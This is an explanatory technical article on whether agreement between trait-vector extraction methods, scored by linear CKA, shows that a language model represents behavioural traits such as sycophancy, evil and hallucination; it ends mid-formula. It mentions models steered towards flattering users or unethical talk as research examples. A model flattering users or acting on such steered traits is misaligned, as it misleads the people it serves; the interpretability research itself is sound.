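# Agreement between extraction methods, measured by linear CKA, as evidence that a language model represents a behavioural trait

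## What is a trait vector, and what would make it a real representation?

A trait vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a behavioural trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a taste for risk. Different extraction methods can produce different vectors for the same trait. To check whether the model represents the trait, a researcher may therefore use several methods, compare the results with a similarity score called linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), and take a high score to mean that the trait is a real internal representation. Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect alignment, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). A researcher might count anything above about 0.7 as agreement. Whether a high score supports the conclusion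 depends on how the vectors were extracted and on what "real" means.

### Activations, contrast sets and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is typically a few thousand. Each layer adds its output to its input, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines a trait vector as a direction in the $d$-dimensional space of the residual stream at a chosen layer.

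To find that direction, researchers start with a contrast set, which contains texts with the trait and texts without it, often in pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes a common form in which both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter corresponds to the behaviour of interest and the other to its opposite. Running the model on pair $i$ gives two activations, $h_i^+$ for the text with the trait and $h_i^-$ for the text without it.

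Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Choosing the size of $\alpha$ is partly guesswork. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, fixed it at 2.0 for three models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues first scale the vector to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that their coefficient is comparable across stages of a model's training.

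### The persona-vector pipeline

The running example is a pipeline that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025. They call a trait vector a "persona vector". According to Anthropic's announcement, *Persona vectors* (2025), the pipeline needs only a trait's name and a description in ordinary language, and the rest is automatic. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

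Wu and Henriksson reimplemented the pipeline. For each trait, they write two kinds of system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question, with five wordings of each kind. For sycophancy, one kind tells the model to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy, and the other tells it to be candid. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt, and a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They discard answers that score below 50 on either.

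The filter matters because a model told to be evil will sometimes refuse, and counting a refusal as an evil answer would weaken the contrast. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to altruism, keeps a pair of answers only if the positive answer scores at least 50 for the trait and the negative answer scores below 50.

The next step is to run each surviving answer through the model and record the activations at every layer. Wu and Henriksson average them over all tokens of the answer, then subtract the mean for the trait-free answers from the mean for the trait answers. This gives one vector per layer, and they choose the vector from a layer near the middle of the model. The last step is to validate the vector by steering. When Anthropic's researchers added the evil vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

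Each of these steps involves a choice. Averaging over the answer is one way to reduce many activations to one, but Wu and Henriksson also computed vectors from the average over the prompt and from the last prompt token alone. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) mostly uses activations from the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. Averaging over the answer and using the last prompt token both count as "difference of means", though they measure the model at different moments.

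### Six ways to turn activations into a vector

The *difference of means* is the formula in the pipeline above. For $N$ pairs it reads

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^-$$

and averaging the pairwise differences gives the identical vector, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Im and Li prove that it is the best constant shift in one exact sense: adding it to the negative activations brings them as close as possible, in mean squared distance, to their positive partners.

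The *first principal component of the pair differences* is the direction along which those differences vary most:

$$v = \mathrm{TopPC}\big(\{h_i^+ - h_i^-\}\big)$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't determine the sign of the vector, so $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid. EasySteer, a software framework for steering (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), chooses the sign by projecting the contrast set onto the vector and flipping it if the negative texts score higher. A well-known variant, linear artificial tomography, first scales every difference to length one. Implementations also form pairs differently. *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for such methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), pairs activations at random, whereas *SWORDBENCH*, its counterpart for image models (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), always pairs a positive with a negative.

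The *first principal component of all activations* drops the pairing and pools everything:

$$v = \mathrm{TopPC}\big(\{h_i^+\} \cup \{h_i^-\}\big)$$

This formula does not use the labels, so if the texts differ more in topic or length than in the trait, the component will reflect topic or length. Wu and colleagues use only the positive texts for their PCA baseline, and report no significant difference when they use the whole set.

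A *linear probe* is a classifier with one weight per dimension. Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, a number between 0 and 1, predicts the label $y$ of each activation $h$, and the weights then serve as the vector:

$$v = \arg\min_w \sum_j \mathcal{L}\big(y_j, \sigma(w \cdot h_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Weights that separate two classes well may not point along the difference between the classes, because some of the weights may serve to cancel noise. Zaigrajew and colleagues include a method that tries to correct for this.

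*Sparse autoencoder features* come from a separate network, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector for feature $k$ is that feature's column in the decoder matrix, $v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}[:,k]$. The autoencoder is trained without labels for the trait, so somebody has to choose $k$. Xu and colleagues let the user search automatically written descriptions of the features, while one variant in AXBENCH takes the feature that best separates the labelled training texts. Zaigrajew and colleagues also compute a difference of means among the features and pass the result back through the decoder, which gives a mixture of many columns.

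*Vectors trained by gradient descent* start from the behaviour. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the added vector, so as to make the responses $y$ that show the trait as probable as possible given their prompts $x$:

$$v = \arg\max_w \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\ h \leftarrow h + w\big)$$

This version, AXBENCH's supervised steering vector, needs no negative texts. AXBENCH also introduces ReFT-r1, which is trained jointly to detect a concept and steer towards it.

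Im and Li describe a toy case in which some of these definitions give very different results. Every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector $v^*$. The difference of means recovers $v^*$ exactly. The first principal component of the pair differences is undefined, because identical differences have no variance. The first principal component of all activations captures whatever else varies among the texts, and in their illustration it is nearly at right angles to $v^*$. A classifier finds roughly the right direction but the wrong length. Two of the four formulas miss a trait direction that is perfect by construction, so low agreement between methods is poor evidence that a trait is absent.

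### When "method" means the texts

"Extraction method" can also mean the way researchers get the model to show the trait. Two methods that differ in this sense may apply the same formula to different data.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so a system prompt is of little use. Instead, they described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and asked what Alex would do in some situation. They also tried a dialogue in which Alex speaks and a narrated story about him. For the evil trait, vectors from all three kinds of text raised the judge's trait score, which averaged 1.6 without steering. Averaged over tests in all three formats, the score rose by 12.8 points with the description vector, 9.9 with the dialogue vector and 12.2 with the narration vector. Of the nine combinations of vector and test format,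 only the dialogue vector tested on narration fell short of statistical significance. Still, they found that each way of eliciting the persona brought out different facets of it, so three vectors that all raise the evil score may not represent quite the same thing.

Work on emotions makes a different distinction, between texts that the model writes and texts that it reads. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) calls these generation and comprehension. Generation kept the vectors for different emotions further apart in all seven comparisons. In SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct, for example, the average cosine similarity between emotions was 0.357 under generation and 0.665 under comprehension. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026),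 warns that even "generation-based extraction" is too loose a label. It lists eight settings that the label leaves unspecified, and finds that two studies using it can get essentially uncorrelated results.

The risk-taking study takes this furthest, comparing nine extraction methods. Six of them share a formula but draw their contrast from different sources: broad personality profiles, descriptions of risk-taking dispositions, instructions for the specific task, or the model's own earlier choices. When interpreting agreement among the nine, it helps to know which methods differ in formula and which in contrast source. Formulas applied to one contrast set all inherit the quirks of its texts, whereas contrast sets from different sources may have different quirks.

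### Three claims inside "real internal representation"

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models encode high-level concepts as linear structures in their activation space, in the simplest case as directions. If it is true of a trait, the same direction can be used both to measure how strongly the trait is present and to change its strength.

Zaigrajew and colleagues call the hypothesis the foundational assumption for steering, but note that researchers dispute how universal it is. Extracting a vector cannot settle this dispute, because any two sets of texts have a difference of means, even sets that differ only in punctuation. The existence of a vector is therefore no evidence that the trait is a real internal representation. That claim must mean more than that a vector exists, and it can mean at least three things.

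**The trait can be read from the activations.** Projecting the activations onto the vector separates new texts that have the trait from those that don't. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built 385 trait vectors from a model's first-person answers to scenario prompts, then applied them to quoted lines from 256 fictional characters. The resulting profiles correlated with the characters' profiles in a personality-quiz dataset at a median of 0.328, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the traits reached that figure. The quotations contain almost no trait words, so matching vocabulary could not explain the correlation. The paper concludes that the vectors encode the trait concepts rather than the text patterns of the original prompts. The vectors do transfer to new text, but a correlation across a whole profile could come mostly from a few broad dimensions, such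 as how likeable a character is, so it does not show that each of the 385 vectors represents a distinct trait.

**The direction is specific to the trait.** This fails when one label covers several directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) extracted separate vectors for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. Their cosine similarity was 0.84 in a Gemma model and -0.11 in a Llama model. Steering also separated the two in Llama, where the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59% and the factual vector changed it by only 19%. "The sycophancy vector" might therefore be a fair description in Gemma, but in Llama the phrase covers two different directions. The criterion also fails when one direction serves several labels. Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw their evil and impolite vectors move in parallel during training, and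 suggest that the two representations may be intertwined.

**The model uses the direction when it produces the behaviour.** This is the strongest of the three claims, and it does not follow from being able to read the trait from the direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares a probe for risk calibration with one for eagerness to use tools. Both explained about 79% of the variance in held-out data, and their vectors had similar lengths. Steering with the tool-use vector changed behaviour, with an effect size of 0.39. Steering with the risk vector had an effect size of 0.00 at best and otherwise only suppressed behaviour. The paper concludes that the risk direction accompanies cautious or bold behaviour without helping to cause it. That may be a little strong for a failure to steer in one set-up, but the result shows that a direction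 can be readable and still be useless for steering.

Anthropic's announcement treats successful steering as proof of a cause-and-effect relation between vector and behaviour. That is true of a model with the vector added, but it does not quite establish that the model uses the vector without steering either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour does not single out one vector, since distinct vectors can have equivalent effects. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, uses the linear representation hypothesis to test steering vectors. If they encode concepts, breaking them down with a sparse autoencoder should recover the features for those concepts more often than chance. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods in a small Gemma model, recovery never exceeded 0.4%, and no method at any layer beat chance. This result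 depends on the quality of the autoencoder's features, though, and Wu and colleagues point out that no true set of features exists to check them against.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came close to the practice in the opening paragraph, though without CKA. In *The Assistant Axis*, they looked for a direction that measures how far a model is behaving as its default assistant. They extracted vectors for hundreds of roles, such as bard, consultant and ghost, and then obtained the assistant direction in two ways: as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the role vectors, and as the first principal component of the role vectors. The similarity between the two directions exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they tested. They also steered the models to validate their interpretation, and found that steering away from the assistant end made the models more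 likely to take on other personas.

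## What does linear CKA compute when it is given trait vectors?

Lu and colleagues compared their two assistant directions by computing a single similarity between the two vectors. Linear CKA compares two matrices, so a researcher applying it to trait vectors must first decide what the rows and columns represent. There seems to be no standard choice for comparing extraction methods, and the same vectors can score 1 under one choice and close to 0 under another.

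### The formula

Let $X$ be a matrix with $n$ rows and $p_1$ columns, and $Y$ a matrix with $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. Row $i$ must stand for the same item in both. The columns need not correspond, and one matrix can have more of them than the other. The first step is to subtract each column's mean from that column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, then compute

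$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator takes the inner product of every column of $X$ with every column of $Y$, squares each one and adds them up. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The numerator can also be written in terms of rows:

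$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}$$

Here $XX^\top$ is the Gram matrix of $X$, the $n \times n$ table of inner products between its rows. An entry is large and positive when two items differ from the average item in the same direction. Linear CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the Frobenius norm of each table. *SOTAlign* (2026) proves that this is the cosine between the two centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector of $n^2$ numbers. The score is high when items that lie close together in $X$ also lie close together in $Y$.

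Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is the same as two older statistics, Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951) and the RV coefficient (1976). In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues trace the alignment of Gram matrices to a 2001 machine-learning paper and the emphasis on centring to one from 2012.

### Comparing networks whose neurons do not correspond

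Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare layers within a network and across networks. Two networks trained from different random weights may learn much the same thing but store it in different neurons. Neuron 12 in one network then has no counterpart in the other, and the two layers may not have the same number of neurons. Comparing columns one by one therefore doesn't work, but the Gram matrices are still comparable because both are $n \times n$ however many neurons each layer has.

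This explains why the score is built to ignore rotations. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), then replacing $X$ with $XQ$ gives

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

and the score stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all of $X$ by one positive number also makes no difference, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

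Kornblith and colleagues deliberately kept CKA sensitive to uneven stretching. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of measures, ignores it, along with every other invertible linear transformation. They prove that any measure that ignores all these transformations gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as examples, as long as the rows are linearly independent. Trait vectors are nearly always in this position, with a handful of traits as the examples and thousands of dimensions, so CCA would be useless for them and CKA is a sensible choice in this respect.

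"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested linear CKA on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the test found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with any CCA variant. This advantage mostly disappeared on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where every measure did reasonably well and two did slightly better than linear CKA. The test only identifies which of several layers scores highest, so it needs no cut-off between similar and dissimilar.

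Because uneven stretching matters, directions with a lot of variance count for more. Write $u_X^i$ for the $i$-th eigenvector of $XX^\top$ and $\lambda_X^i$ for its eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance along that component. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

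so each pair of components contributes in proportion to the product of its variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) measured the consequence by disturbing one principal component of a dataset and comparing the result with the original. The effect on CKA grew with the square of that component's variance. A component with ten times the variance therefore counts about a hundred times as much, and two matrices can score close to 1 because they share one large component while disagreeing on all the small ones.

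Whether that is a fault depends on the question being asked. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and another with the proportions reversed. The two are identical when compared by linear regression, because each contains both signals, but very different when compared by representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA that also compares tables of similarities.

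### Which matrix?

An extraction method gives one vector of $d$ numbers for a trait. There are three natural ways to make a matrix out of such vectors.

| Rows | Columns | Size of each method's matrix | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Hidden dimensions | $k \times d$ | Whether the two methods arrange the $k$ traits in the same way |
| Prompts | One projection | $n \times 1$ | The squared correlation between two sets of trait readings |
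| Hidden dimensions | One vector | $d \times 1$ | The squared correlation between the entries of two vectors |

### Traits as rows

Suppose two methods each give a vector for each of $k$ traits, and the researcher stacks each method's vectors into a matrix with one row per trait. Each matrix's Gram matrix shows how the traits lie relative to one another, for instance whether evil is closer to impoliteness than to sycophancy. Linear CKA measures how similar the two methods' Gram matrices are.

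With a single trait there is no arrangement to compare. The column means are the row itself, centring leaves only zeros, and the score is 0/0. With two traits the score exists but carries no information. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two trait vectors. After centring, the rows are $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$, and the Gram matrix is

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

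Any two distinct vectors give this same table up to a scale factor, and CKA ignores scale, so the score is exactly 1. A study that extracted only sycophancy and risk-taking would therefore find perfect agreement between any two methods, even if one produced random vectors. More generally, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes that $k$ items span at most $k-1$ dimensions after centring, so small sets of traits leave little room for disagreement.

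Three traits are enough for a more interesting failure. Let $e_1, \dots, e_6$ be the six coordinate axes of a six-dimensional space. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, method A gives $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, while method B gives $e_4$, $e_5$ and $e_6$. The cosine between the two evil vectors is 0, and so are the other two same-trait cosines. Yet the three vectors from each method have length one and stand at right angles to one another, so both centred Gram matrices are

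$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13&\tfrac23&-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}$$

and CKA is 1. Method B's vectors are a rotated copy of method A's, and the score cannot distinguish a rotated copy from the original. It would also be 1 if method B had mixed up its labels and called the sycophancy vector "evil", because every pair of traits is equally far apart. The score of 1 is correct as an answer to the question that CKA asks, which is whether both methods arrange the traits alike. It does not answer whether they found the same direction for sycophancy.

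The example is fairly realistic, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) confirms that ordinary CKA comes out too high when columns greatly outnumber rows. Debiased CKA corrects for this, but its formula needs at least four rows. It also discards the diagonal of the Gram matrix, so if four trait vectors are exactly perpendicular to each other, all the remaining entries are zero and the debiased score is 0/0.

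CKA can also understate agreement when two methods find the same directions but give them different lengths. Suppose both methods give $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, except that method B's evil vector is ten times as long. Every same-trait cosine is 1, but CKA falls to 0.72 because the long vector dominates method B's Gram matrix. This could easily happen, since a difference of means is longer for traits that change the activations a lot, while the length of a probe's weights depends on the training setup. Scaling every trait vector to length one before the comparison prevents this.

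The score can also change when some of the vectors are reversed. Suppose three trait vectors have length one and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. If method B gives the same vectors as method A but reverses one, the score drops from 1 to 0.87. If it reverses all three, the score stays at 1. A method based on principal components doesn't determine the sign, so an arbitrary choice can lower its score unless somebody fixes the signs first, as Xu and colleagues do.

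### Prompts as rows

A researcher can also compare what the vectors measure. Run the model on $n$ prompts, record an activation $h_i$ for each, and project it onto both trait vectors. Each method now has a single column of $n$ readings, $h_i \cdot v_A$ or $h_i \cdot v_B$. For single columns, the CKA formula reduces to the squared correlation:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=r^2=\frac{(v_A^\top\Sigma\,v_B)^2}{(v_A^\top\Sigma\,v_A)(v_B^\top\Sigma\,v_B)}$$

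where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over the chosen prompts. If the activations varied equally in every direction, this would be the squared cosine between the vectors. In practice they vary far more in some directions than in others, and the difference can be large.

Take three dimensions, with variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along each of the others. Method A gives $v_A = (0.3, 0.954, 0)$ and method B gives $v_B = (0.3, 0, 0.954)$. Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.09, which puts them about 85 degrees apart. To get the correlation between the readings:

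$$v_A^\top\Sigma\,v_B = 100\times0.3\times0.3 = 9$$

$$v_A^\top\Sigma\,v_A = v_B^\top\Sigma\,v_B = 9+0.91 = 9.91$$

$$r = 9/9.91\approx0.91,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=r^2\approx0.82$$

The same two vectors would score 0.008 if the variance were equal in all directions. The high score comes entirely from the first axis, which makes up only a small part of both vectors but accounts for most of the variation in their readings.

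A CKA of 0.82 is a fair description for monitoring a model on prompts like these, because one vector could nearly replace the other. It is badly misleading for steering, because adding $v_A$ with a coefficient of 1 moves the activation by 0.3 along the shared axis, where the standard deviation is 10, and by 0.954 along the second axis, where the standard deviation is 1. The shift along the shared axis is tiny compared with the model's ordinary variation, and nearly all of the total shift is in a direction that $v_B$ doesn't contain.

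Vectors extracted from real models can also be useful as detectors when there is too little data to fix their directions. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 concepts from synthetic stories. With eight stories on each side of the contrast, the vector for the median concept scored a new story with the concept above one with its opposite 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Yet two vectors for the same concept, extracted from separate sets of eight stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories on each side the cosine was above 0.99, so the disagreement came from too little data and does not show that the method missed the concept.

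The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of vectors, because it determines $\Sigma$. If half the prompts show the trait and half don't, any two vectors that separate the halves will give correlated readings. Suppose each vector separates the halves by five within-half standard deviations, and the two sets of readings are uncorrelated within each half. Then $r = 6.25/7.25 \approx 0.86$ and CKA is about 0.74, entirely because both vectors separate the same two halves.

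Using the full activations as the matrix instead of the projections would be a mistake. If both methods start from the same recorded activations, the two matrices are identical and the score is 1, whatever vectors the methods extract.

### Hidden dimensions as rows

The last option is to treat each trait vector as a column, with one row for each of the model's $d$ hidden dimensions. Each method then gives a $d \times 1$ matrix, and CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of $d$ numbers. Centring subtracts the average entry from each vector. That average is usually small compared with the vector's length, and when it is, the score is close to the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

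Squaring makes moderate agreement look weaker. A cosine of 0.71, which Lu and colleagues' two assistant directions exceeded, becomes about 0.50, and two vectors need a cosine of about 0.84 to score 0.7 in this layout. Squaring also removes the sign, so a vector for sycophancy and its exact opposite, which would steer the model towards candour, get a score of 1. The same is true when prompts are the rows. This may be convenient for principal components, but for any other method a reversed vector is a serious disagreement, and the ordinary cosine would show it as −1.

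Researchers can also make each trait a column instead of a row, which transposes both matrices. The score then measures how much the two sets of vectors span the same directions. In the six-dimensional example, where method A gives $e_1$ to $e_3$ and method B gives $e_4$ to $e_6$, this changes CKA from 1 to 0.11. A standard implementation would accept either orientation without an error. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that a CKA score is ambiguous unless researchers state which estimator they used, because the choice can change the result considerably. Researchers comparing trait vectors also need to state what the rows were.

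### Why ignore rotation inside a single layer?

Kornblith and colleagues had a good reason to ignore rotations, since two separately trained networks have no common axes. But two extraction methods applied to the same layer of the same model share the same axes (dimension 12 is the same for both), so the cosine between their sycophancy vectors is a good measure of whether they found the same direction.

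Rotation also affects what the model computes, because later layers respond to particular directions. Csiszárik and colleagues connected the lower part of one image classifier to the upper part of another through a linear map and checked whether the combined network still worked. They note that rotating the map's output leaves CKA unchanged, although most rotations make the combined network useless. In another experiment, they connected a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. These experiments used whole layers of image networks rather than trait vectors, but they show that a representation can become useless to the rest of the network without any change in CKA, and can stay useful when CKA falls.

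Scherbakov and colleagues used plain cosines to compare five ways of formatting the prompt within one layer of one Qwen model. The cosines averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 across the concepts. To compare models, which have different widths and axes, they built a table of cosines between all pairs of concepts in each model and compared the tables. This is very close to CKA with traits as rows. They also compared each concept's row of the table across models, which reveals differences between concepts that a single score would not show. The median rank correlation was 0.987, but some procedural concepts had lower correlations, such as 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution".

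Within one layer, CKA is a poor substitute for same-trait cosines but a reasonable supplement, because it can show things they cannot, such as whether two methods organise a whole set of traits in the same way. Suppose every vector from method B equals method A's vector plus one fixed extra vector, perhaps because method B's prompts all contain the same additional instruction. The extra vector could change every same-trait cosine, but centring removes it, so CKA with traits as rows is 1. This is useful for studying how traits relate to one another, although anyone who steers with method B's vectors will also be adding the extra vector.

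The case for using CKA is much stronger when the vectors come from different models or layers. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, recorded how the activation for each of about 1,000 words shifts when the surrounding prompt changes. They then compared models using debiased CKA, with words as rows. Other models' agreement with Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the study, correlated at 0.78 with their scores on a general knowledge test and only weakly with their size. Because CKA captures only how the shifts relate to one another, they added a second measure that compares the subspaces the shifts span.

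van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, come closer to trait vectors. They extracted vectors for 171 emotions at almost every layer of two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each vector was the average activation over nine short stories about the emotion, after removing directions that also varied among neutral stories. They stacked the vectors into one matrix per layer, with emotions as rows, and computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers. They repeated the analysis with stories written by each of the two models. In Apertus, layers 2 to 11 were almost identical to one another, and so were layers 22 to 31, with a transition in between where the score fell as low as 0.33 on one set of stories and 0.58 on the other. In Gemma, no pair of layers scored below 0.73.

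At each layer, they also identified the direction that best matched human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). In Gemma, the correlation between those ratings and the first principal component of the emotion vectors fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 on Gemma's own stories, while CKA stayed high. The valence directions at neighbouring layers had cosines of at most about 0.55 in absolute value. Some of this may be noise, because a valence direction is hard to estimate at layers where the correlation is weak. Van der Ben and colleagues still conclude that similarity between layers "does not guarantee a shared valence direction".

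In Apertus, CKA is close to 1 from layer 2 to layer 11, while the correlation between the first principal component and valence stays near 0.02 on Apertus's stories. One large component, unrelated to valence, may pass through those layers almost unchanged and dominate the score. This is an inference from the published correlations, but the eigenvalue formula would lead us to expect it.

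## What is a score above 0.7 taken to show, and what would chance give?

A CKA score only measures how similar two matrices are, so a claim about the model needs a further argument. The strongest version relies on extraction methods making different errors. For instance, a principal component follows whatever varies most, while a probe may put weight on dimensions that merely cancel noise. An artefact of one method should therefore be missing from the others. If the methods still agree above 0.7, the part they share can't come from any one method, so it must come from the model.

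Scientists reason like this whenever they measure one quantity with several instruments. For the argument to work, the errors must be independent, which is doubtful when every method starts from the same texts. A score above 0.7 must also be unlikely when there is nothing to agree on, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. If $R$ is the claim that the model represents the trait, then

$$\frac{P(R\mid \mathrm{CKA}>0.7)}{P(\text{not }R\mid \mathrm{CKA}>0.7)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(\mathrm{CKA}>0.7\mid R)}{P(\mathrm{CKA}>0.7\mid \text{not }R)}$$

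If methods score above 0.7 in 95% of cases when $R$ is true and in 5% of cases when it is false, a score above 0.7 multiplies the odds of $R$ by 19. If the percentages are 99% and 98%, the odds barely change. Nobody knows these percentages for real traits. But we can calculate what unrelated vectors score by chance, and if they already score above 0.7, the percentage when $R$ is false must be high.

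### Where does 0.7 come from?

No paper seems to state a 0.7 rule for extraction methods, derive it, or say how many rows it assumes. The closest published comparisons use other measures. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, for example, compares a difference of means with a principal component by cosine similarity, and its threshold applies to the difference in steering effect, not to the similarity of the vectors. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test needed no threshold.

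Model fingerprinting, which tests whether one language model derives from another, does have a cut-off for CKA. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the fingerprinting method REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. REEF's matrices have 200 prompts as rows and full activations as columns. Even if 0.5 worked well for those matrices, that would not be evidence that it suits a matrix of ten trait vectors.

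Psychologists commonly use 0.7 as the minimum reliability for a questionnaire, where reliability is the share of variance in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. This is useful only as a comparison, because chance gives different scores on the two measures. Unrelated questions have a reliability of about 0, so 0.7 is far above chance, but unrelated matrices can have a CKA score anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on their shape.

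### Chance depends on what the rows are

With hidden dimensions as rows, it is hard to reach 0.7 by accident. The entries of the two vectors need a correlation of about 0.84, while two unrelated vectors with 4,096 independent entries score 1/4,095 on average, or about 0.0002. Real trait vectors are less random than that, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure this unevenness with the participation ratio

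$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal direction. It is a soft count of the directions that matter. If $N$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is exactly $N$. Two unrelated vectors from a distribution centred on zero with a PR of 50 have a squared cosine of roughly 1/50, or 0.02. That figure is a calculation rather than a published result, as are the chance levels for prompts and traits below. It suggests that in this layout a score above 0.7 is far beyond chance, and the remaining worry is whether the methods share an error.

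When the rows are prompts, two vectors in random directions again score roughly 1/PR, but PR now describes the activations over the chosen prompts. If a single direction carries nearly all the variance in those activations, PR is close to 1 and almost any two vectors will score highly. This is why the two vectors 85 degrees apart scored 0.82.

With traits as rows, PR has the opposite effect, and the chance level is highest when the variance is spread over many directions. Suppose method A gives $n$ trait vectors drawn independently from a normal distribution, and method B gives another $n$ drawn from the same distribution, independently of A's. Let $T=\sum_k\lambda_k$ and $S=\sum_k\lambda_k^2$.

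The numerator of CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry. An off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different trait vectors. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so these products tend to cancel. A diagonal entry is a squared length, which is always positive, so these products add up. After centring, the numerator averages $(n-1)T^2$. The squared Frobenius norm of each Gram matrix averages $(n-1)(T^2+nS)$, and dividing one by the other gives

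$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{T^2}{T^2+nS}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{\mathrm{PR}+n}$$

If the two methods have different participation ratios, the formula becomes

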